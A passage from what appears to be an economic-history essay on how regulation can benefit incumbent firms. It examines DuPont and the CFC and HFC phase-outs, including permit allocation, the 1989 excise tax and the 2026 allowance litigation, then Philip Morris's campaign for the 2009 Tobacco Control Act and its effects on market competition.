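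DuPont's largest rivals were also in a different position from the legal bars, because ICI and Atochem, which made CFCs too, had the research budgets to develop their own substitutes. Maxwell and Briscoe count the large producers as joint winners from the treaty, despite the Europeans' suspicions. They identify the main losers as small producers, especially in developing countries, that could make CFCs but could not compete in the replacement chemicals.

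## Who profited from the CFC phase-out, and its repetition with HFCs, 1988 to 2026

To carry out the Montreal Protocol, the EPA issued a rule in August 1988 that gave permits to make or import CFCs to the five domestic producers and a number of importers, in proportion to their business in 1986. The permits were free, and holders could sell them. DuPont received 45.9 percent of the CFC permits and Allied-Signal received 24.4 percent, according to the Federal Trade Commission's *Comments of the Staff of the Bureau of Economics* (1988). DuPont also received 48 percent of the permits for halons, related chemicals used in fire extinguishers.

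Free permits let existing producers keep the quota rent that a cap creates. The companies that sold the most in 1986 get the largest share, and a newcomer has to buy permits from the companies it hopes to compete with.

### The $7.2 billion estimate

EPA officials calculated that producers could make $7.2 billion in added profits from the price rises if the government did not intervene, the Los Angeles Times reported in *EPA Urges Curbs on Profits From Ozone Treaty*. If those profits had been divided in proportion to the CFC permits, DuPont would have received about $3.3 billion. David Doniger of the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, called it intolerable that the companies responsible for the damage should profit from the rules meant to stop it. Joseph Steed of DuPont replied that the company expected no windfall.

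Steed's denial could have been right. The FTC staff listed three conditions that would shrink the windfall: higher unit costs at lower volumes, plants that producers could not put to other uses, and buyers who cut back sharply when the price rose. The staff had no information on whether any applied to CFCs. Their estimate also concerned the treaty's original schedule, which let half of production continue. Governments soon replaced that schedule with a ban.

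In *EPA's Safety Assessment of Substitutes for Ozone-Depleting Chemicals*, testimony for the auditing agency of Congress, Hembra (1989) quoted the EPA's reasons for giving the permits away: free quotas were simple to run, economically efficient and "clearly lawful." But the EPA also conceded that the windfall might give producers a reason to delay the substitutes. It asked for comments on three remedies: a fee on producers, an auction of the permits, and direct requirements such as recycling.

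The FTC staff explained that the delay could arise because a producer that develops a good substitute reduces demand for CFCs, which lowers the value of everyone's permits, including its own. A company without permits has no such conflict, but the companies best able to invent substitutes seemed to be the permit holders. The staff did not expect innovation to stop, because a producer could still sell the permits it no longer needed and risked losing customers if a rival developed a substitute first.

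The staff preferred an auction to the other possible remedies. To set a fee that took the whole windfall, the EPA would have to know each producer's cost of making one more unit, and producers would have an incentive to mislead it. A fee set too high would cut output below the treaty's limit, while one set too low would leave producers with part of the windfall. In an auction, bidders would reveal what the permits are worth, and companies would avoid the expense of lobbying for a larger allotment. An auction would not prevent a large producer from hoarding permits to keep prices up, so the staff suggested that the EPA keep the power to reassign unused ones.

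DuPont objected that taking the money would slow the development of alternatives. To a similar argument, that producers needed the windfall to pay for research, the staff replied that a company decides whether to develop a product by comparing expected costs and returns, and can borrow if the product looks profitable. The funding argument was especially weak for DuPont, which reported spending just over $30 million on alternatives in 1988, far less than its possible share of the windfall.

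The law was a more serious obstacle. Federal agencies may not levy taxes without authority from Congress, and several courts had ruled that a fee for a government service could not exceed the cost of providing it. A charge based on the producers' windfall would far exceed the EPA's costs. But the Supreme Court had upheld license fees on imported oil in 1976. Those fees had replaced the import quotas that Stigler used as his example of regulation benefiting an industry. The Justice Department thought the EPA could hold auctions, but Hembra warned that if a court struck one down, the United States might fail to comply with the treaty. He advised leaving the matter to Congress.

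### The excise tax of 1989

Later that year, Congress passed a tax on CFCs and halons that took effect in January 1990. The base rate was $1.37 a pound, multiplied by a factor for how much damage each chemical does to ozone. CFC-12, the refrigerant in most car air conditioners, had a factor of 1, so it was taxed at the full rate. CFC-113, a solvent, had a factor of 0.8. The tax also covered imported goods that contained these chemicals or were made with them, so American manufacturers could not escape it by moving abroad. Congress added more chemicals in 1990 and raised the rates sharply in 1992.

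Sara Boroshok, an economist at the Internal Revenue Service, gives the tax rates and revenue in two articles, *Environmental Excise Taxes, Focusing on Ozone-Depleting Chemicals, 1993* and *Environmental Excise Taxes, 1994-1995*.

| Year | Base rate per pound | Revenue |
|---|---|---|
| 1992 | $1.67 | $580.2 million |
| 1993 | $3.35 | $757.1 million |
| 1994 | $4.35 | $611.8 million |
| 1995 | $5.35 | $515.3 million |

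Revenue fell after 1993 because sales fell faster than the tax rate rose. Businesses sold or used 375 million pounds of the taxed chemicals in 1993 and 135 million in 1995. Over the four years the Treasury collected about $2.5 billion. That figure can't simply be subtracted from the EPA's $7.2 billion, because the tax covered more chemicals and the phase-out had become much faster.

Boroshok describes two views of the tax's effect. One is that it raised prices and so cut CFC use by more than the treaty required. The other is that it worked as a windfall profits tax, taking profits that producers would have made from the cap.

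Both can be right, depending on the size of the tax. In the earlier quota rent example, a cap of 50 units raises the price to 12 and leaves producers a margin of 6. A tax of 4 a unit does not change the price, because buyers will still pay 12 for 50 units. The producers' margin drops to 2, and the government collects 200 of their 300 in profit. With a tax of 8, sellers need at least 14 to cover their costs, and at that price buyers want only 30 units. The tax then restricts output more than the cap does, and the quota rent disappears.

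Production fell faster than the treaty required. Hoerner, who studied the tax as a model for other environmental taxes, gives it part of the credit. Boroshok gives more of the credit to the Clean Air Act of 1990, which set a national deadline of January 1996, and to the industry's work on substitutes. Because the American limits were stricter than the treaty's, the fast decline does not prove that the tax had eliminated the rent.

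Some of the rent probably lasted until the end of the phase-out. Companies stockpiled CFCs before the ban, and afterwards the United States had between 90 million and 150 million pounds in storage, which retailed at $28 to $40 a pound. Even after subtracting distribution costs, that price was many times the tax. Chemical, automobile and packaging manufacturers held about 90 percent of the stock and had committed it to larger customers under long-term contracts, leaving small companies to compete for the rest.

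### What DuPont gained from the substitutes

DuPont had expected to profit mainly from CFC replacements, where it hoped to face less competition, and the tax did not reduce those profits. Congress did not tax HCFCs, and to the extent that the tax raised CFC prices, it helped DuPont sell the alternatives.

The competition was considerable. By early 1989 ICI was spending about $83 million on its search for substitutes and planned a $50 million plant in the United States. Allied-Signal expected to spend more than $250 million over ten years and had joined forces with Atochem. Both companies had pilot plants. More than a dozen chemical producers shared the cost of testing the new compounds for toxicity, which reduced the advantage of starting early.

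Many customers also stopped buying the industry's products altogether. Electronics makers had used CFC-113 to clean circuit boards. Rather than switch to another DuPont solvent, they turned to water-based cleaners or to "no-clean" soldering methods, which leave no residue that needs removing. In 1989 the EPA was already gathering safety data on water-based cleaners and terpenes, which are solvents made from plants.

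Owners of existing equipment were slow to replace or convert it. By the end of 1995 they had replaced about a quarter of the large building chillers that ran on CFCs. They had converted only 5,000 of the roughly 90 million air-conditioned cars on American roads from CFC-12. Most of the demand for substitutes therefore had to come from new equipment.

Then governments restricted the substitutes. In 1988 DuPont had announced commercial production of HFC-134a, HCFC-141b and HCFC-142b, and it was making HCFC-123 in a pilot plant. The three HCFCs still damaged ozone to some degree. The Clean Air Act of 1990 and a 1992 amendment to the Montreal Protocol scheduled the end of HCFCs, and the EPA (1993) moved some of the deadlines earlier in a December 1993 rule. HCFCs remained a business for many years, but DuPont had less time to earn back its investment than CFC makers had.

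DuPont's spending on substitutes shows that it took them seriously, but not that they were profitable. The market was smaller, more crowded and shorter-lived than DuPont had hoped. Supporting the treaty may still have been better for the company than the alternative it feared in 1986, a rapid phase-out that applied only to American firms. DuPont also remained one of the two companies that did most to invent the next generations of refrigerants, along with Honeywell, which had merged with Allied-Signal.

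### HFCs become the restricted product

HFCs do not harm ozone, but they are powerful greenhouse gases, so regulators targeted them next as their use grew. By then, DuPont and Honeywell had developed and patented HFOs, which break down quickly and do little damage to either ozone or the climate. In 2015 DuPont spun off Chemours, which took over its refrigerants. Both Chemours and Honeywell still sold HFCs, so each was again selling the old product while hoping to sell its replacement.

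This time some large rivals objected. In 2015 the EPA barred HFCs from a range of uses under its authority over replacements for ozone-depleting chemicals. Mexichem and Arkema, which made HFCs, sued. Arkema's predecessor, Atochem, had also opposed the Montreal Protocol. Honeywell and Chemours joined the case to defend the EPA. In 2017 a federal appeals court ruled that the agency could not use this authority to require companies that had already switched to HFCs to replace them, and the Supreme Court declined to hear an appeal.

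After that defeat, the industry needed a new law to get nationwide limits. American producers had backed the Kigali Amendment of 2016, which added HFCs to the Montreal Protocol, although the United States did not ratify it until 2022. They also backed the American Innovation and Manufacturing (AIM) Act, which Congress passed with support from both parties and President Trump signed in 2020. The act requires HFC production and consumption to fall by 85 percent by 2036, from a baseline drawn mainly from 2011 to 2013. The limit has been 60 percent of the baseline since 2024 and drops to 30 percent in 2029.

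The EPA again allocated most allowances by past market share, using each company's three best years between 2011 and 2019. Chemours had urged this method, citing thirty years of precedent. HARDI and PHCC, trade associations for distributors and contractors, describe the precedent in their *Brief of Amici Curiae Heating, Air-Conditioning & Refrigeration Distributors International* (2026). The industry had also strongly supported allocation by market share in 1988. Many companies that made one generation of refrigerants went on to make the next, so the allowances have tended to go to the same firms. The AIM Act has no equivalent of the 1989 tax.

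### A lawsuit over who gets the allowances

The FTC staff warned in 1988 that free permits would lead companies to spend money fighting over their shares. One such fight reached the Supreme Court in 2026 as *RMS of Georgia v. EPA*, No. 25-1079. RMS of Georgia, which does business as Choice Refrigerants, had received fewer HFC allowances than it wanted. Its opponents, the Air-Conditioning, Heating and Refrigeration Institute and the Alliance for Responsible Atmospheric Policy, said in their *Brief in Opposition* (2026) that Choice had let another company act as its official importer, which reduced its allowances under the EPA's method.

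Choice argued that the AIM Act was unconstitutional because Congress had given the EPA "unbounded discretion" to choose who could take part in a multibillion-dollar market (Climate Litigation Database, *RMS of Georgia, LLC, d/b/a Choice Refrigerants v. EPA*, 2026). Under the nondelegation doctrine, Congress must give an agency an "intelligible principle" to follow when delegating such power. West Virginia and 20 other states (2026) supported Choice, as did the Cato Institute in a brief (Berry, Skorup and Xenos, 2026).

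A federal appeals court rejected the argument in August 2025. Judge Florence Pan wrote that Congress had enacted a detailed program and left the EPA discretion only over how to allocate the allowances, according to Bloomberg Law's *Supreme Court Skips Challenge to Federal Agency Power* (2026). The Supreme Court declined to review that decision on 22 June 2026. The allowance system therefore stands, but the refusal does not settle the constitutional question.

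In 1980, DuPont helped organize the lobby now called the Alliance for Responsible Atmospheric Policy to resist limits on CFCs. In this case, the Alliance was defending limits on HFCs.

### The 2026 delay

In May 2026, a month before the Supreme Court's decision, the EPA relaxed a different part of the HFC rules. Besides capping total supply, the agency sets dates after which buyers may no longer install new equipment that uses HFCs, and it gave supermarkets and cold-storage warehouses five or six more years. Chemnick (2026) reported in *EPA's HFC delay tests Trump's made in America agenda* that the EPA put the savings at $976 million by 2050 but fully counted only the lower purchase price of older systems.

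Many manufacturers were angry. John Hurst, who directs the Alliance, said the delay rewarded companies that had not invested and punished those that had. HillPhoenix, which makes supermarket refrigeration equipment, had tripled its workforce at a Georgia factory to be ready for the original dates. Solstice Advanced Materials, which Honeywell spun off to sell its refrigerants, asked for shorter extensions. These companies had invested because of the rule, so they had a reason to defend it whatever they had thought of it at first.

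The delay does not change the cap in the AIM Act. If supermarkets keep installing HFC equipment while HFC supply falls to 30 percent of the baseline, HFC prices should rise, as a HillPhoenix executive told the EPA they would. Holders of free allowances would profit more. A company that holds allowances and also sells HFOs would recover on HFCs some of what it lost on HFOs. Solstice's objection therefore suggests that it expected to make more from HFOs.

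Carbon dioxide, which anyone can supply, competes with HFOs as a replacement, and HillPhoenix's new systems run on it. A rule against the old product does not guarantee that customers will buy the chemical companies' patented replacement, as electronics makers showed in the 1990s.

By November 2026 the EPA faced lawsuits seeking both stricter and looser refrigerant rules. *HVACR Trade Groups Challenge EPA Refrigerant Rule in Federal Court* (Slone, 2026) reported that industry associations had sued to restore the earlier deadlines. California sued in July, after manufacturers and environmental groups had already done so, according to *California sues EPA over delayed climate-friendly coolant rule* (Chemnick, 2026). *The Trump Administration Praised a Georgia Manufacturer* (McKenna, 2026) reported that the manufacturer, Alta Refrigeration, sued because it thought the agency had not relaxed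 the rules enough.

### Keeping the rule and taking the rent

A government can accept a firm's support for a limit without letting the firm keep the extra profit the limit creates. Congress did this in 1989 when it taxed CFCs and left the cap in place. An auction would also have worked, and would have suited a company like Choice better, since Choice could have bid for allowances instead of suing over its import history. Buyers still pay more because of the scarcity under either method, but the money goes to the public.

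Taxing the old product or auctioning allowances for it doesn't take any of the profits from its replacement. That can be an advantage, because those profits encourage companies to develop the replacement. If the concern is that patents on HFOs let two companies charge too much, a government needs other tools, such as a rule that permits carbon dioxide and any other substance that meets the environmental standard.

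Free allowances may also be necessary to win the industry's support. Producers asked for them in both phase-outs, and a company that expects to pay for its permits might oppose the limit. DuPont objected to the proposed fees in 1988 but kept its plan to stop making CFCs, and the phase-out sped up after the tax took effect. By then the treaty was in force and reversing course would have been embarrassing, so this episode is better evidence that a government can tax the rent afterwards without losing the industry's support than that it can announce the tax in advance. But DuPont supported the treaty mainly because it hoped to sell substitutes, and an auction of CFC permits would not have removed that opportunity.

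## Philip Morris's campaign for FDA regulation, 1999 to 2009

DuPont supported a treaty that would create a market for products it hoped to sell. Philip Morris, the largest US cigarette maker, had no replacement for cigarettes ready when it began asking for regulation by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the agency that approves medicines. It was also still fighting the FDA in court.

In August 1996 the FDA had claimed authority over tobacco by classing nicotine as a drug and cigarettes as devices that deliver it. Philip Morris and four other manufacturers sued, and on 21 March 2000 the Supreme Court ruled for them. Drugs and devices must be safe and effective, and cigarettes cannot meet that standard. The Court reasoned that the FDA would therefore have had to ban them, and that Congress had never intended a ban.

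Philip Morris changed its position a few weeks before it won its Supreme Court case against FDA regulation of tobacco. *Thank You for Regulating* (Barker 2009), a law review article critical of the company, cites an internal document of 23 February 2000 that endorsed "sensible regulation," and a newspaper report six days later that the company was open to some regulation. In 1997, the large cigarette companies had accepted limited FDA authority as part of a proposed settlement with the states, but Congress did not approve it. Philip Morris had begun to reconsider its policy internally in October 1998.

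Philip Morris denied that it had reversed itself, saying it had objected only to rules written for medical devices, because they would have led to a ban. The distinction is fair, and the Supreme Court agreed that those rules would have had that effect. But winning the case also helped the company, because the ruling removed the authority the FDA had claimed and left Congress to write a new law, which Philip Morris could help to shape.

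### The internal documents

The best evidence of why Philip Morris sought regulation comes from its own files, which became public after the cigarette makers settled with 46 states in 1998. For *Understanding Philip Morris's pursuit of US government regulation of tobacco*, McDaniel and Malone (2005) searched an online archive of them in the summer of 2004, first for "FDA," "regulatory strategy" and "societal alignment," then for names and phrases they found in the results. About 3,000 of more than 18,000 documents were relevant, mostly from 2000 and 2001. The archive then held only 115 Philip Morris documents from 2003 and none from 2004, so they could learn little about how the company negotiated the bill that eventually became law.

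In 1997 and 1998, between 45 and 49 percent of Americans had an unfavorable view of Philip Morris. In 1999 the company conceived a plan, which it called "Societal Alignment," to meet the public's expectations of a responsible manufacturer. Steve Parrish, its senior vice president for corporate affairs, told the board in March 2001 that government regulation was part of the plan to end the company's isolation and have the public see it as a normal, legitimate corporation. The company also thought that some regulation was inevitable, and that the Republican Congress of 2001 would write a milder law than a later Democratic Congress would.

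Philip Morris gave a somewhat different explanation in public. It had commissioned 12 focus groups to find out why people thought a tobacco company might support regulation, and participants found business reasons more believable than moral ones. A national poll had the same result. The company then decided to emphasize stability, predictability and the need to ensure that only informed adults smoked. Predictability may well have been a real aim, but the company's public statements are weak evidence of it, since the company chose them partly on the basis of market research.

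The poll also found that the share of people with an unfavorable view of Philip Morris fell from 50 to 35 percent when they learned that the company supported FDA regulation. In the same research, 63 percent agreed that FDA regulation would lead people to believe that cigarettes can be safe.

Other polling was meant for legislators. Pollsters first asked registered voters about two extreme positions. Fifty-three percent agreed that the industry needed no further regulation, and 41 percent agreed that the government should regulate it nearly out of existence. The pollsters then described a compromise close to the company's own proposals. Almost any proposal would look moderate after the two extremes, and 70 percent accepted this one.

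Philip Morris's law firm, Arnold & Porter, also wrote several versions of a model bill, and the company gave members of Congress language to use. In 2001 the company favored bills by two Republicans, Representative Tom Davis and Senator Bill Frist, but tried to hide its support. Parrish told the *Washington Post* that the company had "significant problems" with the Davis bill and did not back it. Meanwhile, the company's public relations firm appears to have prepared Davis's talking points and a letter asking his colleagues to co-sponsor the bill. A company lawyer told one congressman that opposition from other cigarette makers was "actually a good thing," because it would keep the bill from looking pro-tobacco.

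The company would not negotiate over the preemption clause in a 1965 law on cigarette labels. The clause barred states from requiring their own warnings, and courts had also read it as blocking some lawsuits for damages, including claims that a company should have put stronger warnings in its advertising. When Frist's staff drafted a provision to repeal the clause, John Scruggs, the company's chief lobbyist, told them that Philip Morris would do everything in its power to kill any bill that included the repeal. Philip Morris's March 2001 white paper explaining its position omitted this condition.

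### What the company asked for and what Congress passed

The Davis and Frist bills failed. In 2004 Philip Morris endorsed a stronger bill by Senators Edward Kennedy and Mike DeWine, which the main health groups also supported. The Senate passed it, but House and Senate negotiators dropped it. Members of Congress introduced new versions in 2005 and 2007, and the House passed one in July 2008 by 326 to 102, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of Tobacco Products*. SourceWatch's *FDA regulation of tobacco legislation*, a page on a campaigning website, reports that the company's lobbyists circulated summaries of the 2007 bill before its sponsors had introduced it.

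President Obama signed the *Family Smoking Prevention and Tobacco Control Act* on 22 June 2009. It was much tougher than the law Philip Morris had wanted in 2001. The table compares the Act's terms, taken from the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Tobacco Regulation* (2009) and ISHN's *Fact sheet* (2009), with the Philip Morris aims that McDaniel and Malone found.

| Subject | Philip Morris's aim in 2001 | The 2009 Act |
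|---|---|---|
| Warnings on packs | Text only, covering 25 percent | Text and graphics, covering the top half of the front and back |
| "Light" and similar labels | Allowed | Forbidden unless the FDA approves the claim |
| Changes to ingredients | None that would make cigarettes unappealing to adult smokers | No such limit on the FDA |
| Nicotine | The FDA may not eliminate it | The FDA may reduce it, but not to zero |
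| Lower-risk products | Judged by the benefit to individual smokers | Judged also by the effect on the whole population |
| 1965 preemption clause | Kept | Kept, but states may limit the time, place and manner of advertising |

Philip Morris got what it wanted on nicotine and much of what it wanted on preemption. It lost on the other four issues, so it did not simply dictate the law.

The Act also contained terms that might favor Philip Morris over its competitors. The most important was premarket review, which was a barrier to new products. *Compromise or Capitulation* (Glantz, Barnes and Eubanks, 2009) explains that products on the market as of 15 February 2007 were exempt. That was the day the sponsors introduced the 2007 bill. Earlier text, which the investment blog ValuePlays quoted in April 2008, had set the date at 1 June 2003, so the change protected products launched between the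 two dates.

A company with a newer product had to show that selling it was appropriate for public health, counting its effect on both smokers and nonsmokers. The Congressional Research Service found it hard to imagine an ordinary cigarette passing this test. A company could avoid the full review by showing that its product was substantially equivalent to one already on sale, or was only a minor modification. During the first 21 months, it could start selling as soon as it had submitted a claim of equivalence. These exceptions were most useful to companies that already sold many brands, since they had plenty of older products of their own for comparison, while a newcomer had none.

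Premarket review therefore also protected Reynolds and Lorillard, the second and third largest cigarette makers, from newcomers. But it favored Philip Morris over the other two, because Philip Morris had the most to protect and a smaller company would now need permission to sell a new product that might win over Philip Morris's customers. Adam Spielman, a Citigroup analyst, told investors that strict regulation could almost rule out new products or marketing, according to MoneyWeek's *How Big Tobacco will benefit from US anti-smoking laws*.

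The limits on advertising also favored the best-known brand. They ended the remaining brand sponsorship of sports and entertainment, and allowed only black text on a white background in publications with many young readers. Philip Morris could rely on Marlboro's fame, while Reynolds needed to tell smokers about Camel. But Barker points out that the limits could also shrink the market. If Philip Morris sells 51 of every 100 cigarettes and the limits reduce total sales to 95, it needs almost 54 percent of the market to sell as many as before. Barker adds that the 1998 settlement had already closed most outlets for advertising, and that the First Amendment restricted how much further the FDA could go.

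The menthol exemption is harder to explain as a favor to Philip Morris alone. The Act banned fruit, candy and other distinctive flavors, but not menthol, which accounted for more than a quarter of a cigarette market worth about $70 billion. More than three-quarters of African American smokers smoked menthols, and seven former health secretaries urged Congress to ban menthol cigarettes too. The Congressional Research Service reported a widespread view that menthol was exempted to secure Philip Morris's support. Yet the top-selling menthol brand was Newport, made by Lorillard, which opposed the bill. A ban would have hurt Lorillard far more than Philip Morris, so if Philip Morris did insist on the exemption, it was protecting its own menthol sales even though this helped a rival. The sponsors told critics that the FDA could still ban menthol later if the evidence justified it.

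Congress also barred the FDA from banning cigarettes outright or requiring a prescription for them, which protected every manufacturer. The industry had argued that prohibition would drive smokers to a black market, and the FDA had used a similar argument in 1996 to explain why it would not impose a ban. Glantz and colleagues criticized much of the Act but did not think these limits gave the industry a fundamental long-term advantage.

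They objected more to the preemption of state product standards. States could still regulate the sale and use of tobacco, but could no longer set their own rules for how companies made it, except for fire safety. Several states had used that power to require cigarettes less likely to start fires while the industry blocked federal action. Uniform national rules are most valuable to companies that sell in every state, as all three large manufacturers did.

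The fees that paid for the FDA's work gave Philip Morris no advantage over smaller companies. The agency divides the total among types of tobacco product, then charges each company according to its share of the excise taxes on that type (Federal Register, 2014). Under the text of the law published by the FDA, no company pays more than its percentage share. Because the excise tax on cigarettes is a fixed amount per cigarette, cigarette makers all pay about the same fee per pack. If they owe $100 million in total, a company with 51 percent of sales pays about $51 million and one with 10 percent pays about $10 million. Congress also told the FDA to set up an office to help companies with fewer than 350 employees comply. Unlike the fees, the cost of applications and laboratory tests does not fall in proportion to sales.

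### The health groups and the rival companies

The Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids, a leading anti-smoking organization, worked for the bill alongside the American Cancer Society, the American Heart Association and the American Lung Association. They were the Baptists in Yandle's terms, but they also bargained hard over details, as bootleggers do. They had opposed the Davis bill in 2001 because they thought a weak law would be worse than none. They argued that if the FDA could not make cigarettes unappealing, companies would cite any small fall in smoking as proof that it had. They supported the 2004 bill because its terms were stronger.

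Their case for regulation was independent of Philip Morris. Smoking killed more than 400,000 Americans a year, yet cigarettes were exempt from the basic testing and disclosure rules that applied to other consumer products. In 2007 the Institute of Medicine, which advises the government on health, concluded that existing measures would reduce smoking somewhat further, but larger and lasting reductions required stronger federal regulation.

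The health groups allied with Philip Morris knew that it might profit from regulation. Vince Willmore of the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids conceded this to Higgins (2009), in *Regulating Tobacco May Benefit Cigarette Giant Philip Morris*, but he called the effect on any company's market share speculative and said that what mattered was shrinking the total market. But when a Philip Morris executive said publicly, after the 2004 bill failed, that the company had "partnered" with the health groups, they wrote to demand that it stop using the word. *Study shows Philip Morris pursued tobacco regulation to enhance its image* (2005), UCSF's summary of McDaniel and Malone's work, describes dividing the health groups as part of the company's plan.

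In 2009 Philip Morris had about 51 percent of the US cigarette market, Reynolds about 28 percent and Lorillard about 10 percent. Reynolds and Lorillard fought the bill, although each said it would accept some form of regulation. In 2004 a Reynolds spokesman had called an earlier version the "most anti-competitive bill passed by Congress in decades," according to Convenience Store News' *Where There's Smoke, There's Ire*. Maura Payne of Reynolds later told Higgins that when companies cannot communicate with customers, existing market trends tend to continue. A rival manufacturer predicted "an industry monopoly" in a statement in CSP Daily News. Alan Blum, a physician who studied the tobacco industry, told a Senate committee that the bill could be renamed the "Marlboro Protection Act."

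Reynolds and Lorillard had their own interests to protect. Senator Richard Burr of North Carolina, where Reynolds had its headquarters, offered an alternative bill to put tobacco under the Department of Health and Human Services rather than the FDA, and his only co-sponsor was the state's other senator. Still, the two companies' opposition is good evidence that they expected to lose ground to Philip Morris. *Big Tobacco Could See Big Benefits in FDA Regulations*, a summary of newspaper coverage from August 2009, reported that some experts expected the Act to force out small, low-priced manufacturers that were taking profits from Reynolds as well as Philip Morris. Reynolds evidently did not think this protection from competitors was worth the restrictions.

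Altria, Philip Morris's parent company, denied that any company would gain an edge, saying that all of them would have to meet the same high standards. But its competitors thought that identical rules would hurt them more than Philip Morris.

### Why some health experts opposed the bill

Glantz and colleagues based much of their criticism on earlier bargains in which the industry accepted an apparent defeat that later benefited it. The 1965 law put warnings on packs but stopped states from regulating cigarette advertising and gave companies a defense in court. In 1970 health advocates helped remove cigarette advertisements from television and radio. This also ended the free anti-smoking messages that broadcasters had been required to air in reply, which had influenced people more than the advertisements had.

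Glantz and colleagues also objected to the three nonvoting seats that the Act gave to manufacturers and growers on the FDA's scientific advisory committee. In 2006 a federal judge had ruled that Philip Morris and other companies violated racketeering law by deceiving the public about smoking, and an appeals court upheld the ruling in May 2009, weeks before the bill passed. Glantz and colleagues thought that this ruling and the Democratic victory of 2008 had given the bill's supporters a chance to demand more. The supporters believed that only a compromise with the industry could pass. They had some reason for caution, since Kennedy's bill had 59 Senate co-sponsors the year before, and with his own vote that made just the 60 needed to overcome a filibuster. Nobody tried to pass a tougher bill without Philip Morris, so it is hard to know who was right.

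Joel Nitzkin of the American Association of Public Health Physicians said that the bill protected existing products while making it harder to introduce less harmful ones, according to a post by Anne Landman on PRWatch. Supporters answered that smokers had already mistaken "light" cigarettes for a safer product. People who smoked them inhaled more deeply or covered the ventilation holes in the filters, and the National Cancer Institute found no convincing evidence of an important health benefit. A strict test for new products might have prevented that mistake, but it might also delay a product that really was safer. The harm from such a delay depends on how many smokers would have switched.

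Andrew von Eschenbach, who ran the FDA under President George W. Bush, feared that people would take FDA regulation as a sign that cigarettes were safe. The company's own poll provided some evidence that they would. Congress responded by forbidding companies to suggest to consumers that the FDA endorsed their products or that FDA regulation made them less harmful. Altria's chief executive had reservations about such limits on free-speech grounds. Glantz and colleagues doubted that courts would let the government stop a company from truthfully saying that the FDA regulated it.

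Michael Siegel of Boston University argued on his blog, Tobacco Analysis, in 2009 that Philip Morris would never have supported the bill if it had substantially threatened cigarette sales and long-term profits. His argument assumes the company was choosing between this law and no law, but in 2001 it already expected some regulation and feared a harsher version. Its sales were falling anyway, by a projected 3.5 percent in 2008, so it could reasonably accept a somewhat faster decline in return for a larger market share or fewer legal risks. Siegel's argument is still a good reason to doubt the most optimistic forecasts of lives saved.

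### Weighing the motives

The documents best support reputation as the company's motive. Parrish's explanation to the board is more persuasive than a press release because he was not trying to win over the public, and he could point to a measurable benefit in the poll. In 2004, one of the company's lawyers also predicted that supporting the bill would solidify its reputation as the most responsible cigarette maker. McDaniel and Malone were more likely to find documents about image because they searched for "societal alignment," the name of the image plan. But they also searched for "FDA," which should have turned up other motives if executives had discussed them often.

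Philip Morris also had commercial reasons to care about its reputation. A bad image hurt its share price, its influence in Washington and its ability to keep good staff, and it made juries less sympathetic. Barker cites a fall of $83.2 billion in the company's stock value in 1998 and 1999.

The evidence that Philip Morris wanted protection from lawsuits is nearly as strong. Scruggs's threat to kill any bill that repealed the preemption clause shows that the company put keeping the clause ahead of passing a bill. A 1998 company legal paper quoted by Glantz and colleagues proposed that adults would accept the inherent risks of smoking and the government would keep them informed of those risks. Philip Morris also cited its support for FDA regulation in its defense against the government's racketeering case. The Act gave the company less than it might have hoped for, because it did not protect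 manufacturers from current or future lawsuits. The Supreme Court had already held in 2008 that smokers could sue under state law over deceptive "light" labels despite the 1965 clause.

The company had a serious interest in lower-risk products. Tan, Kyriss and Glantz (2013), in *Tobacco Company Efforts to Influence*, found a 1999 internal presentation that described harm reduction as a "critical regulatory issue" and working with regulators on how to measure it as desirable. By 2007 Philip Morris had opened a $350 million research center. Smokers distrusted cigarette companies, so a claim of lower risk would be worth much more with the FDA's approval. But the company supported the bill even though it had lost the argument over how the FDA should judge such products. Reynolds, which in 1988 had launched a cigarette that heated tobacco instead of burning it, thought the Act would make lower-risk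 products difficult or impossible to sell. The prospect of selling them probably helped persuade Philip Morris, but it does not explain why the company accepted such strict terms.

Market share is the motive with the weakest documentary support, although it fits the bill's terms and the rivals' reaction well. McDaniel and Malone report no memorandum in which an executive proposed regulation as a way to hold back Reynolds or Lorillard. Barker, who argues that the company captured the legislation, admits that the bill contains "no smoking gun" and calls the split in the industry a mystery. An outsider who had watched the company's representatives described them as confident that they could beat the competition once they knew the rules, but this impression is only suggestive.

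McDaniel and Malone suspected that Philip Morris endorsed the 2004 bill knowing that the FDA provisions would fail, which would have earned it credit for supporting regulation without being subject to it. The company could not have expected the same in 2009, with Democrats in control of Congress and a president ready to sign, but it still lobbied for the bill. By then it must have expected to be better off with the Act than with whatever might come later. An advantage over its rivals would help explain why, since a market leader can accept strict rules more easily when they also bind its competitors. Fear of a harsher law, which the company had expressed in 2001, would also help explain it.

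## What the Tobacco Control Act did to competition, 2009 to 2026

When Congress passed the Act, investors and critics expected it to protect Philip Morris's lead. According to CStore Decisions, Morningstar analyst Philip Gorham said that the more the law limited competition, the harder it would be for companies to take customers from each other. A Reynolds spokesman warned that new rules could "lock in the market leaders." Glantz and colleagues thought that even a perfect health law would help Philip Morris, because it would tend to preserve the status quo. Philip Morris's spokesman replied that the law treated everybody the same.

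### Cigarette shares and sales

Philip Morris's share of US retail cigarette sales has fallen slowly since 2009. It was 49.7 percent in 2009 and 49.1 percent in 2010, according to Reynolds American's *Form 10-K* for 2010, and still about half in 2014, according to Altria's *2014 Annual Report*. Altria's *2025 Annual Report* (2026) puts it at 45.9 percent in 2024 and 45.2 percent in 2025. These figures show a modest decline but don't measure it exactly, because they come from samples of stores and the methods have changed over the years. The samples also miss some sales by small manufacturers, which Reynolds believed made about 16 percent of all cigarettes shipped in 2010.

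Marlboro has held its market share much better than Philip Morris's other brands. Altria told shareholders that Marlboro had 41.6 percent of the market in 2008, and it still had 40.5 percent in 2025. Most of the company's lost share therefore came from brands such as Virginia Slims, Parliament and Basic.

Marlboro's market share only partly fits Reynolds' argument that advertising limits would let existing trends continue. The brand gained 0.6 points in 2008 and, after a small dip in 2009, kept growing to about 44 percent of the market by the mid-2010s, but it has since lost all of that gain. One likely reason is that cigarette companies compete mainly on price, which the advertising limits did not restrict. Rivals caused the 2009 dip by spending more on promotions, according to Convenience Store News' *Altria '09 Cigarette, Smokeless Business Income Up*. The FTC found that price discounts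 made up 86 percent of the $8.06 billion that the largest companies spent on advertising and promotion in 2021.

Lorillard, which had fought the bill, did best in the first full year under the Act. It reported that its sales rose 5.3 percent in 2010 while the industry's fell 3.8 percent, and it credited Newport and its cheaper brand, Maverick. The menthol exemption protected Newport, but few of the Act's provisions had taken effect by then, and Lorillard was already gaining share quickly in early 2010.

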